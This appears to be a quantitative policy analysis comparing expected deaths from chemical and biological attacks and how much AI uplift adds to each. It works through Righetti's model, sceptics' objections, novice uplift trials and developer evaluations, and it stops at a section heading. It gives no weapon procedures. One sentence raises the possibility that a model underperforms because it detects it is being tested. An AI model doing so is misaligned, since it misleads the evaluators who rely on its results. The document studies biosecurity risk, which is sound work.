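Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated how likely biological weapons were to cause human extinction. Their work is useful here mainly for its intermediate steps, which include the chance of a pandemic. Of their three methods, the one closest to Righetti's question starts from Gryphon Scientific's assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens.

Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in American research would cause a global pandemic, and judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure to include misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Deliberate misuse accounts for half of that, or 0.008 to 0.4 percent, a range that includes Righetti's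 estimate of 0.15 percent. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Righetti also drew on Gryphon's work to estimate the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

Gryphon estimated that an influenza pandemic that began in a laboratory would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Combining the low ends of the ranges, and then the high ends, gives 320 to 320,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate misuse. This thousandfold range is too wide to test a model well, but it shows that an estimate of 9,000 is not unusually high.

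Their other two methods estimate the chance of human extinction directly. At a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, participants gave a median 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, this is about 0.02 percent a year, or 1.5 million expected deaths a year in a population of seven billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the answers "highly subjective and unreliable", and the question also covered accidents and attacks by states.

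Extending the power law to attacks that kill more than five billion people gave a far lower extinction risk, 1.4 in a million a year, assuming that one in ten such attacks would eventually lead to extinction. The pandemic method gave a lower risk still, between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million, assuming that one pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction. The paper calls this last assumption "somewhat arbitrary".

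These numbers matter for expected deaths because Righetti's severity range gives almost no weight to extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, multiplied by seven billion people, is about 10,000 expected deaths a year, as many as all the smaller epidemics in his model combined. The pandemic method would add between about 110 and 5,600 a year. All of these figures depend on a guess about how a catastrophe turns into extinction, so it seems better to keep them separate from the main estimate.

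### The sceptics' case

Critics of bioterrorism forecasts mostly argue that very few people would try to start an epidemic and that those who did would fail. Al Mauroni makes both arguments in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a reply to articles about AI, including one by Hersman and Nelson. He also repeats objections that the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg raised in 2005. According to Mauroni, Leitenberg said that studies of bioterrorism used spurious statistics, predicted what nobody could know, and exaggerated the feasibility and consequences of an attack. Each objection corresponds to a quantity in Righetti's model, so we can calculate how much it would lower the total.

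#### Motive

Mauroni asks why an angry loner would choose a disease over a rifle, and challenges his readers to name a terrorist group that wants a pandemic. The question is fair, since the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people without needing a laboratory, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Righetti adds that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters.

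His evidence on the rate of attempts is also weaker than it first appears. He uses a rate of 0.03 attempts per million science graduates a year, but the past cases he considers closest suggest about 0.01. He also compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate American presidents, whose rate he gives as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. This looks like a mistake, because his own appendix describes 32 plots since the Second World War in a country with an average of 175 million adults. That is about one plot per 430 million person-years, or 0.002 per million, which is roughly forty times lower.

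The same appendix gives a rate of one in a billion for a given person, a thirtieth of the model's rate for science graduates. Cutting the rates to a thirtieth only for people without a PhD would lower total expected deaths by about a third, because most of the risk comes from people with PhDs. Making the same cut for all three groups would lower expected deaths from 9,000 to 300. Using the rate from past cases, and cutting the other groups' rates in proportion, would lower them to 3,000.

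If Righetti's rates hold for everyone in each group, two or three people worldwide make a serious attempt each year, nearly all of them without the ability to succeed. Yet Binder's database lists no biological attack or attempt since 2011 that used anything except a toxin. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the rates are too high. Secrecy could explain some of the gap. Specialists told Righetti that the actual number of people in the United States who intend to use ricin is more than thirty times the number in public reports. Public records of attempts to start an epidemic may be just as incomplete, but nobody outside government can check.

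#### Skill and opportunity

Even people who want to cause an epidemic may not be able to. Mauroni doubts that a loner with a high school education could handle dangerous material, turn it into a usable weapon and keep quiet about it. Aum Shinrikyo's experience gives his view some support. The group spent about 60 million dollars on its weapons programmes, failed with biological agents and turned to sarin.

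Mauroni's choice of attacker weakens his argument, however. He explicitly sets aside people like Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 letters, but trained biologists account for most of Righetti's baseline. Removing everyone without a science degree would lower that baseline by a tenth at most.

Leitenberg's practical objections apply to experts too. Mauroni accepts that AI might help with growing and handling an agent, but he sees obtaining the right strain and dispersing it as large obstacles that warnings about AI usually omit. These obstacles would mainly reduce operational success and the chance of an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought only 10 percent of science graduates would get past one of the practical obstacles. Using 10 percent as the operational success rate for all three groups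 would cut expected deaths to about a fifth. Using the bottom of Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic, 10 percent instead of 20, would then halve the remaining deaths.

Specialists disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that releasing an agent that spreads by itself would be much easier than dispersing one that does not. Attackers may also be caught because they reveal something about their plans, as between 21 and 76 percent of lone attackers did in the studies he cites. But another study found an average of 1,900 days between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, so such leaks do not always lead to a quick arrest.

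#### Consequences

Leitenberg's complaint about exaggerated consequences is relevant to the number of deaths. The sources that Righetti compares estimate an average of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of these averages comes from a small chance of outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people. Without those outbreaks, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so Righetti's figure of 2.5 million may be two to six times too high. The experts he surveyed also thought deliberate epidemics of that size were much less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies.

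#### All the objections together

Suppose a sceptic uses the rate of attempts from past cases, 10 percent for operational success, 10 percent for the chance of an epidemic and 1.1 million deaths. Together these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of about 70, from 9,000 deaths a year to roughly 130. The harshest versions of these changes, with a thirtieth of the attempts and 400,000 deaths, would reduce it to about five. Several moderate disagreements together therefore change the estimate much more than any single objection does.

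However, multiplying together the reductions for every objection probably makes the estimate too low. Someone capable enough to succeed in a laboratory is also more likely to overcome the practical obstacles, and people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy", in which each step looks unlikely because the forecaster forgets that the attacker has already passed the earlier ones. But the sceptics can fairly reply that his own inputs contain many judgements, and that there is hardly any data on the most influential one, how often trained biologists try to cause an epidemic.

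A low estimate for lone attackers would not imply a low estimate for all biological attacks. Righetti's model excludes groups of more than five people, such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that do not spread from person to person. He cites a 1993 American government study that estimated a very large anthrax attack on Washington would kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, although he thinks only a group with substantial resources could carry one out. At the low end of that range, each 0.01 percentage points in the yearly probability of such an attack would add 13 expected deaths a year, about 70 times the rate in the historical record.

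## Estimating how much AI adds to each

Neither baseline includes much help from AI. Most recorded chemical attacks happened before anyone could ask a chatbot for advice, and Righetti estimated the effect of future AI systems separately from his biological baseline. He thinks they could add 12,000 expected deaths a year if they reach a level of capability that no published trial has yet found. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for chemical attacks.

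### A formula with missing numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common risk limits across AI companies, calculate harm separately for each route an attacker might take:

expected harm = attempts a year × probability of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI, summed over all routes

Expected harm is again frequency times severity, but frequency is now split into the number of attempts and the share that succeed. AI can lead more people to try, help a larger share succeed, or make each success deadlier. These effects multiply, so if AI raised each of the three terms by half, expected harm would be about 3.4 times as high. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for how a developer releases its system. Public access counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less,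 and a model that anyone can download and modify can count as more.

They estimate every term in this formula for cyberattacks. For biological attacks they examine only the probability of success and set no values for attempts or harm. They give no figure for expected casualties because there is nothing to check it against. A wrong estimate for cybercrime will eventually conflict with breach reports and other data, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three terms would be "structured expert priors", meaning organised guesses. They also found no published exercise that asked biologists for the chance of success at each step, measured against an explicit baseline, in a form that different companies accept.

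The paper does not attempt an estimate for chemical attacks, although the historical record would supply more of the numbers than it does for biological ones. Estimating how much harm AI adds means subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. The record of about seven chemical attacks a year, with about two deaths each, already gives the figure without AI, whereas both figures for biology depend on judgement. Leaving the biological estimate blank is defensible in a paper about method, but a developer that has to divide its testing between the two risks needs some number, even a poor one.

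### Why a lower barrier cuts both ways

Chemical attacks are generally easier than biological ones, so AI has less to improve, but a given improvement produces more additional successes. The table shows two hypothetical attacks, one with two hard stages and one with five. An attacker has to pass every stage to succeed.

| | Two hard stages | Five hard stages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each stage without AI | 50% | 20% |
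| Overall chance without AI | 25% | 0.03% |
| Chance of passing each stage with AI | 100%, the most possible | 40% |
| Overall chance with AI | 100% | 1.02% |
| Gain | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 750 | 10 |

In a two-stage attack, even perfect help can at most quadruple the chance of success. In a five-stage attack, doubling the chance at each stage multiplies the overall chance by 32, but this adds only ten successes per 1,000 attempts because the initial chance is so low. A success in the five-stage attack would have to kill about 75 times as many people as one in the two-stage attack for the added harm per attempt to be equal.

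Perfect help is unrealistic. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the two stages from 50 to 60 percent, the overall chance would rise from 25 to 36 percent, or 110 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The five-stage attack would then need to kill only 11 times as many people.

Both gains shrink if AI cannot help with some of the stages. If one of the two stages stays at 50 percent, the largest possible gain falls from fourfold to twofold. If two of the five stay at 20 percent, the gain falls from 32-fold to eightfold, and the extra successes fall from ten to about two per 1,000 attempts. Anterola and colleagues think AI cannot currently help with some stages of a biological attack, because it mainly supplies information and several of the barriers are physical or depend on practical skill.

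There are two reasons not to rely too much on those barriers. An attacker may have more than one way past an obstacle, and two independent routes with a 20 percent chance each give a 36 percent chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation and specialised biological software may also turn physical obstacles into problems that AI can help to solve.

Past chemical plots give a rough idea of how much harm AI could add by helping more plots succeed. In POICN, people who pursued chemical weapons used one in about half the incidents, so if every plot had succeeded, there would have been only about twice as many attacks. In Binder's data, the agent is known to have killed people in 23 percent of attacks and attempts. If the rest had been as deadly as those, about four times as many people would have died. Any larger increase would require more people to try, or attacks deadlier than past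 ones. These estimates are probably too low, because plots that fail early often leave no public trace.

### Righetti's estimate with AI

Righetti asks what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI would raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. In the second, a panel of judges would rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He assumes that developers have added no further safeguards, to show the value of adding them.

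| | Without future AI | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory PhDs who could succeed in a laboratory | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
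| Expected deaths a year, all reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he expects to try less often. He leaves operational success unchanged, although the scenario includes help with planning. The newly capable people would be less talented on average than those who could manage without AI, and he assumes this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

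He also assumes that people without a PhD would try twice as often, since an attack is more attractive when it seems more likely to work. Someone who expects a year of effort and a 1 percent chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months and 20 percent. This seems plausible, but he has no data on how strong the effect is. With his other inputs unchanged, the added risk falls by nearly half if the rate of attempts stays the same.

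Ability and willingness matter much more together than separately. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their attempt rate to one per million people a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both pushes expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

Trained biologists account for most of the baseline risk, but on Righetti's inputs about two-thirds of the risk AI adds comes from science graduates and only about an eighth from PhDs. Mauroni's doubts about unskilled loners therefore apply more to the added risk than to the baseline, because Righetti's estimate is right only if AI turns people without laboratory training into capable attackers.

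#### The mean is much higher

Righetti's 14,000 is a median, like his baseline, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the results again follow a lognormal curve, the mean is about 80,000 deaths a year, compared with 9,000 without AI, so AI adds about 70,000 instead of the 12,000 found by comparing medians. On the same assumption, the reviewers' range of 550 to 250,000 gives a mean of about 66,000, compared with 19,000 without AI, so AI adds about 47,000. Using means instead of medians therefore changes the estimate more than using the reviewers' forecast instead of Righetti's.

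The median answers of the six subject-matter experts, taken alone, give inconsistent estimates of how much AI adds. Their median for expected deaths rises from 5,000 a year to 7,000 with AI. Their median chance of an epidemic triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which would raise expected deaths to 15,000 a year if epidemics stayed the same size. These estimates probably differ because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. With so few experts, the figure of 2,000 added deaths is weak evidence of how much AI adds.

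Someone sceptical of the baseline should expect AI to add fewer deaths, though still many times their own starting figure. Together, the moderate objections to Righetti's baseline cut it from 9,000 deaths a year to about 130. Applying the same objections to the AI scenario gives about 1,400 expected deaths a year, so AI adds roughly 1,300. The increase is elevenfold, compared with sevenfold without these objections, because the sceptic attributes a smaller share of the risk to PhDs, whom AI helps least.

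In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. His estimate then rises to 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

All these estimates are conditional on AI passing Righetti's tests, so the next question is how close current systems are to passing them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the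 assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group either.

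So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main result extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which would put the AI group at about 17 percent, 11 points above the internet group. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a gain as large as the ten points in Righetti's test.

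A model that pools all five tasks, chosen after the results were seen, estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a reduction in success. If a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to each of three tasks in a row, the overall gain would be nearly threefold, but the same model estimates a gain of only 1.32-fold for the three central tasks. This is probably because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, so gains on separate tasks do not simply multiply.

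There was better evidence that AI helped people make progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, since Righetti thinks success in the laboratory depends largely on persistence. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of its models fell over time.

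The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it measured help with only part of an attack. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Earlier hands-on studies, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, were smaller or shorter.

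### Large gains on paper

Studies of tasks done on a computer find much bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. Novices with and without AI did about equally well on one test, which required long written answers about virology.

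The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also reports rapid progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models are up to 60 percent better than people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and up to 90 percent better at diagnosing problems with laboratory experiments. The report also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

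The fivefold gain in written plans is compatible with the laboratory result, where the group with AI did about one percentage point worse. If writing the plan is only one of several hard stages, better plans raise the overall chance of success much less than practical help would. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not recognise a model's wrong answers and may not know how to use the model well. The second problem could shrink quickly as people get used to AI, and the first might also shrink if models make fewer mistakes.

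Developers' own results, which Anterola and colleagues collected up to April 2026, are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) produced laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) the figure was 1.97, just below the twofold gain that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested.

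A plan can also score twice as high and still fail at the same point. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. OpenAI described the biological uplift from GPT-5.5, released the same month, as "modest".

The choice of comparison group can also hide an effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, found no gain over a comparable open model in a trial with human participants. This is a fair measure of what one more release adds when attackers can already download a similar model, but not of what AI as a whole has added, because the comparison group had AI too.

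The evidence suggests that AI gives novices a modest amount of practical help and much more help with knowledge and planning. Nobody has shown that a model passes Righetti's laboratory test, but the only large trial was too small to rule it out, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Neither zero nor his figure of 12,000 added deaths is therefore a sound estimate of the harm from current systems.

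### No comparable chemical trial

No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps novices with chemical work in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, but it tested written plans. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used a model that had not yet been released, and some used a search engine first and the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

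Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10 percent of the grading scale, and appeared both in new plans and in revisions of old ones. Only radiological plans met that standard. AI did not measurably improve the scientific quality of chemical plans, although people who revised an existing chemical plan with AI improved its practical side by almost enough to count as material. Biological plans improved the least.

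| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Material improvement from AI | No | No |
| AI-assisted plans with expert-level instructions | 69% | 19% |
| Average chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Average chance that it would cause the intended mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

The experts rated the model's instructions far more highly in chemistry, yet chemical plans did not become materially better. Perhaps people could already find what they needed with a search engine, which would fit the idea that AI has less to improve when an attack is easier. The experts also thought the AI-assisted chemical plans were about four times as likely to cause mass casualties (at least 100 people killed or hurt). These are guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and the study did not cover epidemics that kill millions.

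Developers and researchers mostly assess chemical risk by testing models with sets of questions. The developer of the Beam model ran a human trial for biology but only a multiple-choice test for chemistry, and acknowledges that a high score would not by itself show an ability to produce weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of many models, also uses question sets to assess chemical knowledge. The human baseline for one of these sets, 43.3 percent, came from just two experts. AISI reports that chemistry is "fast catching up" with biology in its own question sets, so the lack of human trials for chemistry probably doesn't mean that models know less about it.

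Estimating added chemical deaths therefore requires borrowing assumptions from other work. If AI multiplied chemical attackers' chance of success by 1.42, as Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical biological task, Binder's 16 deaths a year would rise to 23, an addition of about seven. With the high baseline of 31, the addition would be 13. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, as Righetti assumes for people without a PhD, Binder's figure would rise to 45, an addition of 29.

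These additions assume that every attacker uses AI and that lack of skill is what holds attackers back. Both assumptions seem doubtful for the insurgent groups behind many of the attacks in Binder's data. But the additions also leave out very large attacks, and nobody has tested whether AI makes those more likely.

### Attackers who would have used another weapon

Even a correct count of the extra chemical attacks would overstate the harm that AI adds if some of the attackers would otherwise have used a bomb or a gun. Added harm compares two worlds, so the deaths that those attackers would have caused anyway have to come off the total:

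added harm = deaths from the extra chemical attacks − deaths from the attacks they replace

Suppose AI leads to ten more chemical attacks a year, each killing two people, for a total of 20 deaths. If six of the ten attackers would otherwise have carried out a bombing or shooting that also killed two people, those attacks would have killed 12, so AI adds only eight deaths. If the bombings and shootings would have killed four people each, AI reduces total deaths by four, because the six attackers switched to a less deadly weapon.

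This second case is plausible because most chemical attacks kill nobody. Righetti points out that a terrorist who wants to kill more than 100 people could use explosives or hijack an aircraft. But some attackers have no realistic alternative, or would not have attacked without AI, and all the deaths they cause count as added harm. Nobody seems to have measured how large each group is.

Substitution hardly matters for a successful epidemic attack. If an attacker who would otherwise have shot 50 people starts an epidemic that kills 2.5 million, the attack adds almost the full 2.5 million deaths. Failed attempts slightly reduce the harm AI adds, because someone who spends a year failing to make a virus isn't planning a shooting. In Righetti's scenario, AI draws in two or three more people a year and adds 12,000 deaths. Even if each of those people would otherwise have killed 50 people, accounting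 for that would lower the total by only about 130.

Attackers can also switch between chemical and biological weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did. If AI made biological weapons easier to produce, a similar group might persist with them instead of turning to chemicals, which would reduce deaths from chemical attacks but raise the chance of an epidemic. Estimating the harm from each kind of attack separately, with the other held fixed, leaves out this effect.

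Substitution probably reduces the estimate of harm added by AI most for ordinary murders. A person who wants to kill a relative or a business rival usually has other ways to do it, so AI that helps with poisoning may change the method in many cases without changing the number of deaths.

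## Comparing the two totals and finding where they would be equal

AI would have to multiply deaths from chemical attacks several hundredfold to match the deaths that Righetti thinks it could add through epidemics. Past chemical attacks killed 6 to 31 people a year, depending on the count. Righetti estimates that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks if it passed both of his tests and developers added no further safeguards. His reviewers' median answers imply 6,000 a year.

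### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how much AI increases chemical deaths, so the multipliers in the table are assumptions. Only the increase counts as added harm, so a fivefold rise adds four times the baseline:

added chemical deaths = baseline × (multiplier − 1)

| Chemical baseline, deaths a year | Assumed multiplier | Added chemical deaths a year | Righetti's 12,000 divided by this | Reviewers' 6,000 divided by this |
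|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 24 | 500 | 250 |
| 16 | 5 | 64 | 188 | 94 |
| 31 | 5 | 124 | 97 | 48 |
| 31 | 20 | 589 | 20 | 10 |
| 31 | 100 | 3,069 | 4 | 2 |

Assuming a fivefold increase is already generous, since the assumptions borrowed from biology gave only 7 to 29 extra deaths a year. A hundredfold increase would mean 3,100 chemical deaths a year, more than three times the total Tin, Pepper and colleagues counted over 49 years.

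The biological figures are differences between medians, but the chemical figures are based on means. Using rough means for the biological figures too raises the biological addition to about 70,000 deaths a year on Righetti's estimates and 47,000 on his reviewers'. These are about 560 and 380 times the chemical addition of 124.

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey also points to a large gap. On the question Righetti considers closest to his AI scenario, participants' estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3 percent to about 2 percent. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, this increase would add about 42,000 deaths a year. The gap is wider in his second scenario, where AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. His own median rises by 50,000 deaths a year, and the subject-matter experts' median rises by 63,000.

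However, all these biological estimates depend on AI reaching a capability that no published trial has found. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it does, and that otherwise it adds nothing. The estimate of 12,000 deaths then falls to 1,200, about ten times the chemical figure.

The two totals also cover different attackers, because Righetti's model leaves out the larger groups behind many of the chemical attacks. Adding organised groups to the biological total or removing them from the chemical total would widen the gap.

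### Where the two sides would be equal

The next table starts from the high chemical baseline with a fivefold increase, compared with Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths for biological attacks. Each row changes one assumption until the two kinds of attack have the same added harm.

| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for chemical deaths | 5 | 388 |
| Extra chemical attacks a year, if each kills 1.9 people | about 65 | 6,300 |
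| Extra chemical attacks a year, if each kills 7 people | about 18 | 1,700 |
| Extra chemical attacks a year, if each kills 5,000 people | none | 2.4 |
| Deaths AI adds through epidemics | 12,000 a year | 124 a year |
| Chance that AI passes the tests | 100% | 1% |

The break-even points for ordinary chemical attacks are far above the rates seen in the past. Even 1,700 extra attacks a year would be almost five a day, while the average during the wars in Syria and Iraq was about 25 a year. The figure of seven deaths per attack is also probably too high, and at Binder's average of 1.9, breaking even would take 17 extra attacks a day. Governments would presumably respond long before attacks became that frequent. Righetti similarly expects small biological attacks to provoke a defensive response after the first few.

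If each chemical attack killed 5,000 people, fewer attacks would be needed to cause 12,000 deaths a year, but there would still have to be 2.4 a year. Half a century has passed without a chemical attack that large. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record allows for an average of at most about 280 deaths a year from such attacks. AI would have to add more than 40 times that number to reach 12,000.

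The biological estimate could more plausibly be about 100 times too high. If the moderate objections to Righetti's model are right, AI would add about 1,300 biological deaths a year, still ten times the chemical figure. The harshest versions of the objections leave a baseline of about five deaths a year, and if AI again raised that elevenfold, it would add about 50. AI would then add more deaths from chemical attacks than from biological ones with the middle or high chemical baseline, but not with the low one. If AI adds only 7 to 29 chemical deaths a year, it would add more biological deaths even on the harshest assumptions.

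#### One chance in 20,000

The break-even point can also be expressed as a probability. If an epidemic attack would kill 2.5 million people, AI adds 124 expected deaths a year by raising the yearly chance of one by 0.005 percentage points:

124 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000

If AI raises the chance by more than that, biological attacks add more harm; if it raises it by less, chemical attacks do. Righetti's estimates imply a rise of 0.9 percentage points, about 180 times the break-even point. (The ratio is not 97, as in the comparison of deaths, because his median chance times his average severity does not equal his median for deaths.)

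The break-even chance depends on how many people an epidemic would kill. Elsewhere in his report, Righetti cites a historical average of about 300,000 deaths per epidemic. With that figure, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 2,400 a year, which is still far below his estimate.

No historical record could show whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point. Fifty years without an epidemic attack rules out only a yearly chance above about 5.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 at that level would take about 60,000 years without an attack. Even a record that long would measure the total risk, while the comparison needs only the part that AI adds.

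People also find it hard to judge such small probabilities. To help his reviewers, Righetti listed some familiar ones, including a chance of about one in 15,000 that a randomly chosen American is a Harvard student. Unlike Harvard's enrollment, which most people know roughly, the number of people who would try to start an epidemic is unknown. Two careful forecasters could therefore differ a hundredfold on this number and reach opposite rankings, even if they agreed on everything about chemical attacks.

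### Without epidemics, chemical attacks come first

If we leave out epidemics and use only the historical record, the ranking reverses.

| | Chemical attacks | Biological attacks without epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in past attacks | 6 to 31 | 0.18 |
| Added deaths if AI multiplies both by five | 24 to 124 | 0.7 |

Chemical attacks now cause between 33 and 172 times as many deaths as biological ones. This ratio stays the same if AI increases both death tolls by the same factor. To reverse the ranking again, AI would have to increase deaths from biological attacks by a factor at least 33 times as large as the factor for chemical attacks.

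This calculation understates the expected harm of biological attacks because it leaves out agents that can kill many people without spreading from person to person. In the 1993 government study, the very large anthrax attack would kill at least 130,000 people. If the yearly chance of such an attack were about one in 8,000, it would cause about 16 expected deaths a year, which matches Binder's figure for chemical attacks. Chemical attacks therefore clearly have the higher expected harm only if the yearly chance of any very large biological attack, contagious or not, is extremely low.

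Both rankings use expected harm, so choosing expected harm over worst cases does not by itself bring chemical risk close to biological risk.

The tail also has a large effect on the biological estimate. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, with a 5 percent chance of a higher number. In a lognormal distribution with that range, epidemics that kill more than 10 million people contribute about 40 percent of the average. According to his instructions to reviewers, excluding these epidemics lowers the average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million.

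A simpler example in the same instructions has three possible outcomes: a 50 percent chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40 percent chance of 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of 10 million. Righetti gives the average as 1.4 million and attributes two-thirds of it to the largest outcome. The correct average is about 1.05 million, and the largest outcome contributes 96 percent of it.

Uncertainty about the model's other inputs has a similar effect. If the results of Righetti's 100,000 runs are lognormal, the most pessimistic 5 percent account for about half of the mean, both with and without AI. About half of the expected harm would then come from combinations of assumptions that he considers unlikely.

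Ranking attacks by expected harm is different from ranking them by their worst case. Evidence that very few trained biologists would try to cause an epidemic would lower the expected harm of biological attacks but leave their worst case unchanged. Someone who weights large events more than in proportion to their size would need even stronger evidence to rank chemical attacks first.

### Four ways to get the comparison wrong

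#### Subtracting percentiles

The difference between two medians, such as the figure of 12,000, is usually not the median increase in harm. As an example, the table gives invented numbers of expected deaths a year under three equally likely sets of assumptions.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Second set | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Third set | 9,900 | 61,000 | 51,100 |
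| Median | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Mean | 4,000 | 23,000 | 19,000 |

Subtracting the median without AI from the median with AI gives 3,000, but the median increase is 4,900. These figures differ because the two medians come from different sets of assumptions. The difference between the means, 23,000 minus 4,000, does equal the mean increase of 19,000.

Subtracting the ends of Righetti's baseline range (146 to 35,000) from the ends of his AI range (1,200 to 305,000) gives about 1,100 to 270,000, but this is not a 90 percent range for the deaths that AI adds. To find that range, one has to subtract the baseline result from the AI result within each run of the model and then sort the differences.

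#### Mixing medians with means

The median chemical attack kills nobody, so an analyst who used medians for both sides would put yearly chemical deaths at zero. Using a mean for chemical attacks and a median for biological ones is less obviously wrong, but it understates biological risk. Here it reduces the ratio of biological to chemical deaths from about 560 to 97. Biological risk still ranks higher, but a developer who divided its budget in proportion to these figures would spend almost six times as large a share on chemical risk at a ratio of 97 as at 560.

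#### Comparing total harm with added harm

Dividing 12,000 by the 31 deaths a year in the high chemical baseline compares AI's effect on biological risk with the total chemical risk. The abstract of Righetti's report correctly gives an increase of 12,000 deaths, but his conclusion treats the total of 14,000 as the increase. This makes little difference in his case because the increase is most of the total, but it would matter more for chemical attacks. If AI raises chemical deaths from 16 to 23 a year, treating the total as the increase makes AI's effect look more than three times as large as it is.

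#### Counting deaths on one side and casualties on the other

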